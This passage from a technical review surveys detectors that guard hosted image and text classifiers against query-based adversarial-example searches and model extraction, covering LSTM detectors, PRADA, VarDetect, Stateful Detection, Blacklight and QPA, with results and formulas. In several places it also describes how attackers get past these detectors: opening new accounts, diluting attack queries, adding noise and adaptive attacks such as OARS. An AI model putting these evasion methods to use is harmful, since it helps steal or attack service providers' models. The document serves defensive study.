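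The improvement depended on the features. The 61% result used features from a language model, which turned a text description of each packet into 768 numbers. With 16 hand-picked features, or with features from a network that compressed the raw bytes, the LSTM still did poorly even when it was given the last 64 packets. A longer window doesn't help if the features leave out whatever distinguishes an attack.

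A test by Villarreal-Vasquez and colleagues suggests that 16 steps can be far too few. They gave the LSTM progressively longer histories for nine flagged events, seven of them consecutive. With only one earlier event, the LSTM classified all seven consecutive events as harmless. It began to flag them only when it had between 47 and 98 earlier events. Those flags may have been wrong, though, because they chose the nine events at random from everything flagged, which included false alarms.

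They also compared the LSTM with a hidden Markov model, an older statistical method that treats a sequence as the product of a few hidden states. Both models predicted the last event in sequences of 2 to 1,000 events. The LSTM stayed accurate on the long sequences, while the hidden Markov model got worse. A detector trained only on harmless traffic needs this ability, but predicting normal activity well does not guarantee that it will recognise an attack.

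A window that suits packets or log events may be too short for queries. The NES attack sends about 200 near-copies of a picture before each step, so a window of 64 queries would show the repetition but usually not the move from one cluster of copies to the next. Model extraction can take thousands of queries to show a pattern.

A design like Misra and colleagues' might get around this. Each step of their LSTM covers a minute of traffic instead of a packet, so 64 steps cover about an hour. If a provider summarised an hour of an account's queries in each step, 64 steps would cover more than two and a half days. The LSTM would lose the order of queries within each hour, so it might need to run alongside a second one that reads individual queries.

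### Which events belong together

Boeder and Januchowski also tried filling the window with the last 16 packets between the same two machines, instead of the last 16 packets overall. The gain was small. The best version still caught about 61% of attack packets, but now without any false positives.

Boeder and Januchowski designed their system for small businesses and tested it on sets of about 40,000 packets. Grouping may matter more on a large inference service, where 16 consecutive queries might come from 16 different customers.

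Misra and colleagues instead pooled the traffic from all 80 servers, because each hijacked computer sends too little to stand out. In the middle of their simulated range, normal traffic at a server fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 1.5 kilobits per second, and a hijacked computer adds about 1.3 at full strength, so a reading from one server is ambiguous. If the fluctuations are independent, averaging over 80 servers divides the standard deviation by √80, or about 9, which reduces it to roughly 0.17. The attack still adds about 1.3 to the average if it reaches every server.

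The detector flagged 99.8% of the minutes in which an attack was building up, with a precision of 1.00. When the attack left out ten servers chosen at random, it flagged 96.4%.

The same reasoning supports monitoring many accounts together to catch a distributed attacker, but real customers don't fluctuate independently. Their queries rise together on weekday mornings or after a popular app adds a feature, and averaging doesn't remove shared changes. The simulation had no shared changes, only random noise around a steady level for each server. A plain average might therefore have detected the attack too, so the result is stronger evidence for pooling than for LSTMs.

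### When to raise the alarm

Misra and colleagues credit much of their accuracy to the rule requiring seven positive outputs in a row, which makes their comparison with other methods hard to interpret. A convolutional network, which scans a block of data for local patterns, had a precision of only 0.74 on the same attacks. But it used 15-minute windows instead of 64-minute ones and had no rule about consecutive positives, so the LSTM's advantage may come partly from the rule.

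The rule also works well only if the detector gives nearly every attack item a high score. Suppose that each query in an attack gets a high score with probability p, independently of the others. The average number of queries before the first run of seven high scores is

(1 − p⁷) / (p⁷(1 − p)).

For p = 0.9, the wait is about 11 queries. For p = 0.61, the share of packets that Boeder and Januchowski's LSTM caught in their main tests, it is about 79. For p = 0.33, the share it caught in the 2019 attacks, it is about 3,500, which is longer than the 3,000-query campaigns that Khilar studied. Real scores tend to come in clusters, so the waits would probably be shorter, but they would still grow steeply as the detector weakened. A provider with a weak detector might do better to count high scores over a longer stretch, such as 20 in the last 100 queries.

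The figures for single packets also understate a detector's usefulness. A detector that catches 61% of attack packets may still detect every attack, because each attack has many packets. Boeder and Januchowski found that their LSTM typically took about a thousand packets to detect one of the first attacks in the test. A thousand queries would be a small part of a large extraction campaign, but many searches for an adversarial example would be finished by then.

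### New attacks and false alarms

The LSTM did much worse on newer attacks. In Boeder and Januchowski's final test, on the recordings from 2019, it caught 31% of attack packets. Retraining it with the 2017 attacks and some harmless traffic from 2019 raised this only to 33%. An ordinary neural network without memory did about as well, at 35%. In the earlier tests, the two networks had also missed mostly the same attacks, though the LSTM raised fewer false alarms.

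Boeder and Januchowski concluded that the choice of network matters less than the features, which fits Cheng and colleagues' results. Other comparisons favour the LSTM. In *AI-Driven Security*, a 2026 study of attacks on internet-connected devices, an LSTM was the best of the models tested, with an accuracy of 80%.

Harmless traffic changes over time too. The 2019 recordings contained much more video, audio and game streaming than the older ones, and Boeder and Januchowski think this may explain part of the drop. They advise businesses to train detectors on harmless traffic from their own networks, because detectors trained only on harmless traffic from elsewhere did much worse in the tests. An inference service would have to keep retraining its detector as customers found new uses for the model.

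Villarreal-Vasquez and colleagues report that the LSTM flagged 287 of 295 malicious events in the four-day break-in, a true positive rate of 97.3%, with a false positive rate of 0.38%. This is weaker evidence than it appears that an LSTM can recognise a long attack, because 177 of the 287 events were of types that had never appeared in training, and they counted all such events as malicious. (They also give the 177 figure as 117, which doesn't fit their totals.) A simple list of known event types would have caught all of these events without a neural network or memory.

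When they removed these events, the LSTM still caught 110 of the remaining 118 (93%), including every event they could match to the experts' own log of the attack. The company's existing security product had raised alerts about the eight it missed. That product had detected only a few steps of the attack, so the two systems complemented each other.

The false alarms are harder to accept. Without the new event types, the LSTM raised 256 false alarms, and only 30% of its alarms were real, even on a computer that was under attack throughout. That is about 64 false alarms a day from one machine, or about 1,900 a day from thirty machines with similar traffic. Some of these alarms may have been correct, because Villarreal-Vasquez and colleagues treated almost everything missing from the experts' log as harmless. Even so, an inference service with thousands of accounts would need either a much lower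 false alarm rate or a rule that combines many flagged events into one case for review.

### Attackers who did not respond to the detector

None of the attackers in these studies changed their behaviour in response to the LSTM. Misra and colleagues' simulated attack grew slowly over 30 minutes to avoid ordinary alarms, but it followed the same plan whether or not the LSTM detected it. Boeder and Januchowski used recordings made before their detector existed. The experts in the four-day break-in took realistic steps, but the LSTM processed the log only afterwards. Cheng and colleagues' simulated attackers chose queries for what they would reveal about the target model, not to avoid detection. The results therefore show how well an LSTM can perform against attackers who do not adapt to it, which is probably the best case for the provider.

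Retraining can restore some of the accuracy that an LSTM loses to deliberately altered data. In *Defending the Defender*, an LSTM that monitored network traffic got worse when a second neural network altered the data to mislead it. After training on a mixture of original and altered data, it reached 98% accuracy. But the test data came from the same mixture, so the LSTM had already trained on alterations of the same kind. An adaptive attacker would look for changes that fool the retrained detector.

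Sun, Alpcan and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Strategic Game for Machine Learning as a Service*, came closer to a test with such attackers, although they didn't use an LSTM. They built a small inference service and ran a search for adversarial examples against it, sending queries in five patterns from full speed to very slow, and counted how many of the attacker's accounts each defence banned in a fixed period. Two detectors designed for denial-of-service attacks each banned 1,635 accounts at full speed, but only about 290 to 300 with the two slowest patterns. The number banned by Chen and colleagues' method of comparing queries fell from 754 to as few as 8. Part of the drop may simply be because a slow attacker sends fewer queries in the period, which also delays the attack.

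Sun and colleagues' own detector, a neural network without memory, banned 1,633 accounts at full speed and never fewer than 954. It used the queries' side effects on the provider's computers, such as processor and memory use, packet size and the time between packets, rather than their content. Sun and colleagues also modelled the contest as a game. The attacker chooses how aggressively to attack from each account, or whether to behave like a normal customer, and the provider decides which accounts to ban, knowing that the detector makes mistakes. An LSTM could process the same measurements alongside the queries, and might detect slow patterns that a network without memory misses.

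## Comparing each query with earlier ones

Between 2018 and 2022, several research groups built detectors simpler than an LSTM. These detectors store past queries, measure how far each new query is from them, and raise an alarm when the distances differ from those expected of a harmless customer. Some use a neural network to measure similarity, but none is trained to model the sequence of queries. They became the baseline for later work, so an LSTM is worth the added complexity only where it outperforms them.

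### Distances that are too regular

Juuti and colleagues built PRADA to detect model extraction from a single account. It relies on the fact that the distances between random points in a box nearly follow a normal distribution. The researchers expected the distances between a harmless customer's pictures to do roughly the same. An attacker who makes synthetic inputs by altering earlier ones moves each by a chosen amount, so the distances cluster around a few values.

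For every new query, PRADA finds the closest stored query to which the model gave the same class, and records the distance between the two. For pictures, this is the Euclidean distance between their pixel values. To save space, PRADA stores the new query only if that distance exceeds a cut-off, about one standard deviation below the average for the queries it has already stored. Once an account has more than 100 recorded distances, PRADA drops any that lie more than three standard deviations from the mean and computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic from the rest:

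W = (Σ aᵢ x₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)².

Here x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest distance, x̄ is the mean distance, and the aᵢ are constants that reflect how a sorted sample from a normal distribution should be spaced. W lies between 0 and 1, and a low value means the distances are far from normally distributed. PRADA raises an alarm when W falls below a threshold δ.

Juuti and colleagues ran four extraction attacks against two small models, one for handwritten digits and one for road signs. The table shows how many queries each attacker had sent when PRADA flagged the attack.

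| Model | δ | False positive rate | Line-search attack | Small-step attack | Large-step attack | Colour attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.96 | 0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | – |
| Road signs | 0.87 | 0% | 5,020 | 430 | Missed | 550 |
| Road signs | 0.90 | 0.6% | 5,020 | 430 | Missed | 480 |
| Road signs | 0.94 | 0.1%, leaving out series of one sign | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 |

PRADA usually detected an attack soon after the attacker switched from natural images to synthetic ones. On digits, the attacker switched after 100 queries, and PRADA raised the alarm 20 or 30 queries later. The line-search attack went undetected for longer because it began with thousands of random images, whose distances appear normally distributed. This delay matters less because Juuti and colleagues found the attack to be a poor way to copy a neural network.

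The false positive rates are per block of 50 queries. A customer who sends 6,000 pictures fills 120 blocks. At a rate of 0.6%, that customer would trigger an average of 0.7 false alarms, so a provider could not close accounts because of these alarms.

A larger gap in PRADA is that it looks for synthetic inputs, so it is likely to miss an attacker who sends only natural pictures. *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) presents VarDetect, which aims to close this gap by comparing an account's queries with the model's training data.

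VarDetect uses a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress an input into a short code and rebuild the input from it. Pal and colleagues trained theirs on the provider's own training pictures and on noisy versions of them, which stood in for attacks, and made it place the two groups in different regions of the code space. VarDetect keeps each account's last 100 queries and measures how far their codes, as a group, lie from those of the training pictures:

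MMD = ‖ average of φ(a) − average of φ(b) ‖,

where a runs over the account's codes, b runs over the training codes, and φ maps each code into a space where a difference between averages reveals a difference between distributions. (MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy.)

With an alarm threshold of 0.5, VarDetect flagged random images, altered natural pictures and natural pictures unrelated to the model's task on all three datasets tested. It did not flag harmless customers, including those who sent pictures of object classes missing from the training data. At a stricter threshold of 0.25, it flagged those customers on two of the three datasets.

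Pal and colleagues then set VarDetect to block attackers at the 0.25 threshold. Without blocking, an attacker with unrelated pictures and a budget of 100,000 queries could copy the road-sign model with 94% accuracy. Blocking reduced this to 7%. It helped much less against attackers who altered real road-sign pictures, reducing the accuracy of their copies from 90% to 54%. On pictures of clothing, the accuracy of such copies fell only from 85% to 76%.

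Dilution also weakened VarDetect. On the clothing dataset, it missed attackers when only 5% of an account's queries belonged to the attack, but caught them at 15%. An attacker who has to stay below 15% must send more than six queries in total for each one that belongs to the attack. Evading PRADA takes a similar number of extra queries. Juuti and colleagues estimated that an attacker who knew its threshold would need at least three to ten for each real one. The extra queries would deter some attackers, but not one with a large budget.

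VarDetect also requires a model with a narrow task. A road-sign service can treat pictures of dogs as suspicious, but a general-purpose service has no clear standard for normal traffic. Seven years after PRADA, Zhao, Li and colleagues still described the defences against extraction as fragmented and hard for practitioners to choose between (*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, 2025).

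### Too many near neighbours

A search for an adversarial example leaves a simpler trace than extraction, because it needs many near-copies of one picture. Chen and colleagues count these directly. Their detector, Stateful Detection, turns each picture into a list of 256 numbers, stores the list with the account's earlier ones, and looks up the k stored lists closest to the new one. It flags the query if their mean distance,

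(1/k) Σ ‖E(q) − E(qⱼ)‖,

is below a threshold, where q is the new query, the qⱼ are its k nearest neighbours and E is the network that produces the lists.

The network E, called a similarity encoder, is needed because distances between raw pixels are a poor guide to whether two pictures look alike. Chen and colleagues trained it on pairs of pictures. For a matching pair (two versions of one picture), training reduces the squared distance between the two lists. For a pair of different pictures, it pushes the lists apart until they are a set margin from each other. The full loss is

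L = ‖eᵢ − eₚ‖² + max(0, m² − ‖eⱼ − eₙ‖²),

where eᵢ and eₚ encode the matching pair, eⱼ and eₙ encode the different pictures, and m is the margin.

The detector uses a k of 50. A larger k allows a more generous threshold at the same false positive rate, which makes an attack harder to hide, but the gain levels off at around 50. A larger k also delays detection. With k at 50, the detector can't flag anything before an account's 51st query. After each detection it clears the account's record, and the count starts again.

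In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the detector caught unmodified attacks almost every time it could. Dividing the Boundary Attack's 14,720 queries by 51 gives about 289, and the detector recorded 288 detections. The same calculation for NES gives 6,376, and the detector recorded 6,377. The number of accounts an attacker needs therefore depends almost entirely on how many queries the attack makes.

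Chen and colleagues also found that attackers can weaken such a detector by disguising their queries, but the most effective disguise they tried still triggered 97 detections on average. From that figure they estimated the time and money an attacker would need to avoid every detection with a single account. If the provider keeps queries for 100 hours, producing one adversarial example takes over a year. If it keeps the last 10,000 queries instead, the attacker has to send about 970,000, which costs roughly $1,500 instead of $20.

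Other researchers applied the same idea to model extraction. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) mentions a detector called SEAT that can force an attacker to open as many as 65 accounts to copy one model. Whether that is a serious obstacle depends on how much an account costs.

### One record for the whole service

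All these detectors keep a separate record for each account, so an attacker who changes accounts starts with an empty record. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a 328-query attack in which the attacker opened a new account after each ban. Stateful Detection rejected six of the queries, and the model answered the other 322. Such a result is unavoidable with this design, because a detector that clears its record after every alarm and needs 51 queries to raise the next one can flag at most one query in 51, or about 2%.

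Newer attacks also need fewer queries. In Li and colleagues' tests on small colour images, HSJA, a faster successor to the Boundary Attack, averaged 1,205 queries. At 51 queries per account, it would need about 24 accounts, compared with the 288 that Chen and colleagues counted for the Boundary Attack.

Solving this problem by putting everyone's queries into one record makes the older detectors far too slow. With a million stored pictures, Stateful Detection took 12 seconds per query and PRADA took 3.4 seconds, while the protected model answered in 0.05 seconds. PRADA would also lose accuracy, because one attacker's queries would barely change the distribution of distances for the whole service.

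Blacklight replaces distances with fingerprints that a computer can look up quickly. For a small colour picture, it works as follows:

1. Add a secret random offset to each pixel value and round the result into coarse bins, 50 levels wide on a scale of 0 to 255. This removes very small changes.
2. Lay the picture's 3,072 values in a row and cut the row into overlapping segments of 20 values, each starting one value after the last. This gives 3,053 segments.
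3. Convert each segment into a number with a one-way hash, a function that always gives the same output for the same segment but is practically impossible to reverse.
4. Keep the top 50 numbers as the picture's fingerprint.
5. Flag the picture if it shares more than 25 of these numbers with any stored fingerprint.

Keeping the top 50 numbers amounts to taking a random sample of the segments, except that identical pictures always give the same sample. If one value moves into a different bin, at most 20 of the 3,053 segments change. On average, this changes about 0.33 numbers in the fingerprint (50 × 20/3,053), so near-copies have nearly identical fingerprints.

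Unrelated pictures must almost never match, because Blacklight compares each new query with everything it has stored. In an earlier version of the paper, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) derived an upper limit on the chance of a match. If D of the N segments differ between two pictures, the chance is at most

Σ C(N − D, k) × C(D, 50 − k) / C(N, 50), summed over k from 26 to 50,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. When three quarters of the segments differ, this comes to about one in 30,000, which would be far too high for a service with a million stored pictures. When nine tenths differ, it is below one in ten trillion. Blacklight thus works well as long as harmless pictures have very few segments in common.

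The 2020 paper compared Blacklight with Stateful Detection on small colour images. It tested both against attackers who continued after every detection, switching accounts when necessary.

| Attack | Queries flagged: Stateful Detection | Queries flagged: Blacklight | Attacks that succeeded: Stateful Detection | Attacks that succeeded: Blacklight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, soft labels | 1.8% | 98.4% | 97% | 0% |
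| NES, hard labels | 1.3% | 98.4% | 85% | 0% |
| Boundary | 1.0% | 68.8% | 82% | 0% |
| ECO | 1.8% | 99.6% | 78% | 0% |
| HSJA | 1.7% | 96.4% | 100% | 0% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Stateful Detection, which Chen and colleagues designed to make attacks expensive for people who have to pay for accounts, but it does show how the method performs when accounts are cheap.

The final paper extended the tests to eight attacks and four image models. Blacklight detected every attack. It needed an average of 2 to 8 queries to detect seven of them and 18 to 42 to detect the Boundary Attack, whose early queries are less alike. Li and colleagues chose to reject flagged queries instead of banning accounts, so that a harmless customer flagged by mistake would lose only one answer. No attack in these tests succeeded within 100,000 queries, but later attacks did succeed, as the next section describes.

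Blacklight may still detect shorter attacks. The 2020 paper simulated more efficient attackers by keeping only a sample of each attack's queries. With 50 queries kept, Blacklight detected every run for four of the attacks and 89% of Boundary runs. With ten kept, the detection rate ranged from 31% to 100%, depending on the attack.

The idea also works on text. In a test on film reviews, Li and colleagues replaced each word with its embedding and fingerprinted the result. Blacklight caught three attacks at their second query, with a false positive rate of 0.49%.

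An attacker can get past Blacklight by waiting for the provider to clear its stored fingerprints, but this is slow. A provider can't store fingerprints forever, so Li and colleagues assume that it clears them every day or two. An attacker who stopped at each rejection and resumed after the next daily clearing would need about three years to finish one adversarial example, even with the fastest attack in the 2020 tests.

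### What it costs to remember

Detectors that compare queries have to store something for every query they may need later, while an LSTM stores one state per account.

| Detector | Storage | Time per query |
|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 1 to 30 MB for an account with 6,000 pictures | 3.4 seconds with a million pictures in one record |
| Stateful Detection | About 0.5 KB per query | 12 seconds with a million pictures in one record |
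| Blacklight | 1.6 KB per query | 4 to 8 milliseconds with a million pictures |
| LSTM with 128 cells | 1 KB per account | About 4 milliseconds in a similar system for card payments |

PRADA uses the most space because it stores whole pictures. Stateful Detection needs little storage. Chen and colleagues calculated that a customer sending 1,800 queries a minute, the maximum Google then allowed, would fill only 5.5 GB in 100 hours, which would cost about 14 cents a month to store. The main limit on Stateful Detection is the time it takes to search.

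Blacklight avoids a long search by using each number in a fingerprint as an entry in an index. To check a new picture, it looks up 50 entries and finds the stored picture that appears in them most often. The time per check hardly increased as the record grew to a million queries. Computing hashes took almost all of that time, and a graphics processor cut the total to 0.4 milliseconds for small pictures and 20 milliseconds for large ones.

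Li and colleagues mention that Facebook's content moderation handled 300 million images a day. At 1.6 KB each, the fingerprints for that many images would take up 480 GB a day. A service of that size could afford the storage, but the volume is a good reason to clear the record often.

### Harmless customers who send near-copies

A fixed camera that sends frames to a hosted model produces a long run of almost identical images, which is the pattern these detectors flag. At one frame per second, it would take less than a minute to send the 51 similar queries that trigger Stateful Detection. If the provider then closed the account, the camera would lose its service soon after being switched on.

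Juuti and colleagues also tested PRADA on pictures like those a self-driving car takes as it approaches a road sign. They used 207 series of 30 pictures, each series showing one sign from a decreasing distance. Pictures were much closer to others in their own series than to those in different series, so the distances between pictures did not follow a normal distribution. At δ = 0.94, the setting needed to catch the large-step attack, PRADA raised many false alarms on this traffic. Juuti and colleagues conclude that it may not be reliable enough for every kind of service.

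Blacklight did better on repetitive material. On Flickr photographs, 80,000 for each of 20 search words, it flagged 0.37% on average and 1.01% for the worst word, "snail". On more than half a million frames from videos of celebrities, it flagged 1.74%. An ordinary image hash, designed to recognise altered copies of a picture, flagged over 10% of the Flickr photographs and 67% of the video frames. Blacklight flags fewer video frames because a small movement of the head or camera changes many segments at once.

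These results are weaker evidence of how Blacklight would handle a fixed camera, because people in the videos move and Li and colleagues removed 33,227 duplicate frames before the test. A camera pointed at an empty corridor at night might produce many duplicates. Noise in the image could change enough segments for Blacklight to accept some frames, but where the picture repeats exactly, it would answer the first frame and reject the rest until something moved or the provider cleared the record. Even if Blacklight rejected only 1.74% of frames, it would reject about 1,500 a day from a camera that sends one every second.

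Because Blacklight compares queries from all accounts, two customers can also trigger it by sending the same popular picture. Li and colleagues had also removed identical copies from the Flickr photographs, about a thousand per search word. A provider could handle exact copies by returning the earlier answer, since an attacker learns nothing new from it. This would not help with near-copies, where queries from a camera and an attacker look most alike. A later section describes a detector that tells the two apart by how the model's answers change.

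### The trade-off between detection and false alarms

When Li and colleagues let attackers alter a picture four times as much as usual, which made the changes more visible, Blacklight detected only 40% of Boundary attacks. Lowering the number of matches needed for an alarm from 25 to 15 raised this to 95%, but also raised the false positive rate from about 0% to 0.74%. At that rate, a service that receives 300 million pictures a day would reject over two million harmless ones. The lower threshold did not improve detection of HSJA, which stayed at 40%.

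Hooda and colleagues derived a general form of this trade-off. They consider a detector that converts each picture x into features H(x) and flags a query if its features lie within a distance τ of those of any stored query. They assume that the distance between any two pictures' features is between K_L and K_U times the distance between the pictures. The attacker adds random noise δ to a stored picture, with standard deviation β in each of the picture's d values. M is the average distance between two harmless pictures.

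The argument has three steps:

1. The features of the noisy copy lie at least K_L × ‖δ‖ from those of the original. The detector can catch the copy only if that is at most τ, so the length of the noise, ‖δ‖, must be no more than τ/K_L.
2. Two harmless pictures cause a false alarm whenever they are within τ/K_U of each other. By Markov's inequality, a positive quantity with average M exceeds a value t with probability at most M/t. The share of harmless pairs that escape a false alarm, 1 − FPR, is therefore at most K_U × M/τ. This can be rearranged as τ ≤ K_U × M/(1 − FPR).
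3. Putting this limit on τ into the first step gives

TPR ≤ Pr(‖δ‖ ≤ R), where R = (K_U/K_L) × M/(1 − FPR).

The highest possible detection rate rises if the provider accepts more false alarms, because R is then larger. It falls if the attacker uses more noise, which tends to make ‖δ‖ larger. It also falls when harmless pictures resemble each other, as in the camera problem, because M is then smaller.

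The theorem shows the direction of the trade-off, but its limit is often too loose to matter in practice. For example, a small colour picture might have d = 3,072 values on a scale from 0 to 1. Noise with β = 0.01 then has a length of about 0.01 × √3,072, or 0.55. Two pictures that typically differ by 0.1 in each value are 5.5 apart, so R is at least 5.5 and the theorem allows a detection rate of practically 100% with no false alarms.

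The theorem also makes detection look easier than it would be in a real service, because its false positive rate refers to a single pair of pictures. A detector with a million stored pictures makes a million comparisons for each query. To keep false alarms to one query in a thousand, it could allow only about one false match per billion pairs, if the comparisons were independent.

Measurements are therefore more useful than the formula. Hooda and colleagues tested Blacklight and PIHA, a detector that compares hashes of an image's colours and textures, on a million small images and on larger ImageNet photographs. Neither detector meets the theorem's assumptions exactly, because their features change in jumps, but in every setting a higher detection rate came with more false positives. Noisier queries made this trade-off worse, and on ImageNet both detectors performed poorly once β rose above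 0.01.

When Hooda and colleagues estimated gradients from noisier queries, the estimates were worse, and following them increased the model's error by less. Distance-based detection therefore remains somewhat useful even when it misses individual queries, because evading it with noise weakens the attack.

### What distances leave out

These detectors make little or no use of the order of queries. PRADA's formula begins by sorting the distances, and VarDetect averages over the last 100 queries. Stateful Detection doesn't consider when the 50 nearest neighbours arrived, as long as they are still in the record. Blacklight looks for a single match anywhere in its record. Shuffling an attack's queries before sending them would change most of these measures very little.

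The order of queries could help separate attackers from harmless customers. An attacker searching for an adversarial example chooses each query using the model's earlier answers, while a camera's frames change when something in front of it moves, whatever the model answers. A detector that measures only the similarity between queries has to treat the two alike or raise its threshold and miss some attacks. Hooda and colleagues' limit applies to such detectors, so one that also uses the order of queries or the model's answers may be able to do better.

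An LSTM can use the order of the queries, but it would add little against the unmodified attacks in these tests. Blacklight usually made its first rejection between the second and eighth query, when the sequence was still short. An LSTM could be more useful for reviewing the queries that a fingerprint match has flagged, where it might recognize that the cameras' queries are not attacks.

A sequence model could add more to the detection of model extraction. An attacker who extracts a model using varied natural images sends few near-duplicate queries for Blacklight to match. PRADA and VarDetect analyze each account separately, a limitation discussed in a later section on distributed campaigns.

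## Linking queries into a graph

Blacklight flags a query when it closely matches a single earlier one, so an attack can succeed if each of its queries stays just below the similarity threshold. Query Provenance Analysis (QPA), a detector for image classifiers, links each query to the earlier one it most resembles and judges the whole linked group. Li and colleagues (not the Li who led the work on Blacklight) introduced QPA in 2024, and their paper appeared in the proceedings of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025.

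### How an attack grows a tree

QPA keeps queries from all accounts in one graph, in which each picture is a point. The graph does not depend on who sent each picture, because Li and colleagues assume that attackers can switch accounts at almost no cost.

To compare pictures, QPA borrows a method from PIHA, a detector that Choi, Shin and Choi (2023) presented in *PIHA*. PIHA turns each picture into a sequence of hashes that, according to Pusan National University, small alterations and colour changes leave the same. It first blurs the picture to remove fine detail, then records its local texture. PIHA flags a picture that shares too many hashes with any stored one. QPA uses the shared fraction as a measure of similarity:

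sim(x, y) = hashes that x and y have in common / hashes per picture.

When a picture arrives, QPA finds the most similar stored picture and links the two only if their similarity reaches a threshold T. The provider starts the graph with about 1,000 harmless pictures and sets T at the 90th percentile of the similarities between them. These pictures also give later harmless queries a variety of pictures to link to, so those queries are less likely to gather in one group.

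Each new picture adds at most one link, so every linked group is a tree. An attacker searching for an adversarial example sends copies of a picture with independent noise added to each. Two copies are about √2 times as far from each other as from the original, so if the attacker has also sent the original, most copies link to it and it becomes a hub. Each step the attacker takes forms a new hub, and the whole attack becomes a chain of hubs. Harmless pictures link more or less at random, if at all. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, 84% of harmless queries had no links.

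### Picking out suspicious trees

QPA gives each tree an anomaly score, which is the sum of the similarities along its links. Two nearly identical holiday photographs with a similarity of 0.9 score 0.9, while an attack of 201 queries joined by 200 links of similarity 0.4 scores 80. An average would give the photographs 0.9 and the attack 0.4, making the photographs look more anomalous. An adaptive attacker can lower the similarity of each query, but the attack still needs many queries, and each one adds to the sum.

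A statistical filter called Grubbs's test then looks for unusually high scores. It calculates

G = (highest score − mean score) / standard deviation

and compares the result with

G_critical = (N − 1)/√N × √(t² / (N − 2 + t²)),

where N is the number of scores and t is the upper critical value of Student's t-distribution with N − 2 degrees of freedom, at a significance level of 0.01/N. The highest score is an outlier if G exceeds G_critical. (The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round.) With 1,000 scores, G_critical is about 4.2. QPA repeats the test until it finds no more outliers.

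The filter is quick, but it can flag harmless groups. Grubbs's test assumes that the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, but most harmless pictures have no links and score zero. Suppose 899 groups score 0, 100 score 0.5, and one harmless group of 16 similar pictures scores 7.5. The filter flags that group because its score is about 27 standard deviations above the mean.

A graph neural network therefore checks the groups that the filter flags. The network describes each point in a graph by repeatedly combining its numbers with those of its neighbours. QPA's information is in the links, so QPA first converts each tree into a line graph, in which every link becomes a point and two points are joined if their links share a picture. A hub with 14 spokes becomes 14 points with 91 connections, since every point is joined to every other, while a chain of 14 links becomes 14 points with only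 13 connections. This makes an attacker's batches easy to tell from a simple chain. The network examines only groups of more than 15 pictures, because smaller ones have too little structure.

Li and colleagues removed parts of the system to see how much each helped detect the HSJA attack. Without the neural network, only 37% of alarms were real, and the false positive rate rose from almost zero to 5.29%. Without the threshold T, detection failed completely on one of the four datasets; on the other three, QPA caught 56% of attack queries on average, and 29% of its alarms were real.

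The neural network learned from five runs of each of six attack methods, and the main tests used the same methods. The results therefore don't show how well it would recognise the tree of a different attack method.

### What stays in memory

After each check, QPA keeps the 20 groups with the highest scores in memory and moves the rest to a database on disk. It compares new pictures only with those in memory. Meanwhile, it links the pictures on disk to their closest matches there and can analyse those groups separately. QPA can therefore still detect a campaign that grows too slowly to stay in the top 20, but later. Every 24 hours, it erases both stores and starts again with harmless pictures.

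QPA processed 7.67 times as many queries per second as Blacklight and 2.25 times as many as PIHA. On a server with 128 processor cores, it averaged 1.9 milliseconds for a small colour photograph and 14.5 milliseconds for a larger one. QPA is faster because it searches fewer pictures. Moving groups to disk made it 3.81 times as fast, so without this step it would probably have been slower than PIHA.

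Keeping twenty groups in memory may be too few for a busy service. Li and colleagues chose that number because it gave the best results against HSJA. Twenty fixed cameras could take up all twenty places, because each would send thousands of similar frames and get a very high score. Detecting new attacks would then depend on the slower search of the database.

### Results against ordinary attacks

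Li and colleagues used four image datasets: handwritten digits, small colour photographs, larger photographs from ImageNet, and celebrity faces. They ran six attacks on 100 pictures from each dataset. NES and Square use soft labels, while the other four need only the class name. Attack queries made up 1% of the traffic. The table shows the share of attack queries each detector flagged, averaged over the three colour datasets. It leaves out the digits because PIHA does not work well on greyscale pictures.

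| Attack | Blacklight | PIHA | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 97% | 93% | 99% |
| Square | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| HSJA | 94% | 95% | 95% |
| QEBA | 94% | 92% | 91% |
| Boundary | 8% | 60% | 97% |
| SurFree | 9% | 24% | 93% |

QPA's advantage comes almost entirely from the attacks Boundary and SurFree, whose queries often fell short of the other detectors' thresholds. On the other four attacks, the three detectors performed about equally. Against QEBA on small photographs, QPA caught 76% of the queries, while the other two detectors each caught at least 95%.

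Its false positive rate on the colour datasets was 0.04%, compared with 0.08% for Blacklight and 0.17% for PIHA. The paper's average for Blacklight is higher, at 0.77%, mostly because Blacklight flagged 13% of harmless queries in one test on digits.

When attacks made up 1% of traffic, nearly all of QPA's alarms were correct. If only one query in 10,000 belonged to an attack, only about 19% of alarms would be correct at the same detection and false positive rates.

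The harmless traffic in these tests also makes detection look easier than it would be on many services, because Li and colleagues drew it from collections of varied pictures. A fixed camera, by contrast, sends near-identical frames, and the shape of the tree might help QPA distinguish these from an attack. If the scene changes slowly, each frame should most resemble the one before, so the frames would form a chain rather than hubs. But the neural network would probably need examples of such chains in its training data.

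QPA also takes longer to raise an alarm. It needed 20 queries on average, compared with about five for each of the others, but 20 queries is still early in most attacks.

### Attackers who adapt

Li, Shan and colleagues, who developed Blacklight, reported in 2022 that it withstood several powerful countermeasures. Lee and colleagues later evaded it with a modified Boundary Attack. In tests in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), Blacklight detected one of the competing attacks 95% of the time and the others every time, but an attack adapted to it evaded detection.

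Li and colleagues tested QPA against OARS, an adaptive attack that learns from a detector's rejections how to avoid being flagged. They combined OARS with each of the six attacks and gave the attacker the detector's verdict on every query. On average, the attacks succeeded 77.63% of the time against Blacklight, 87.72% against PIHA and 4.08% against QPA. The ordinary versions of the attacks had succeeded 92% of the time with no detector, so the two older detectors gave little protection. PIHA's average again leaves out the digits. On the three datasets that both older detectors handled, the attacks succeeded 83.5% of the time against Blacklight, close to PIHA's figure.

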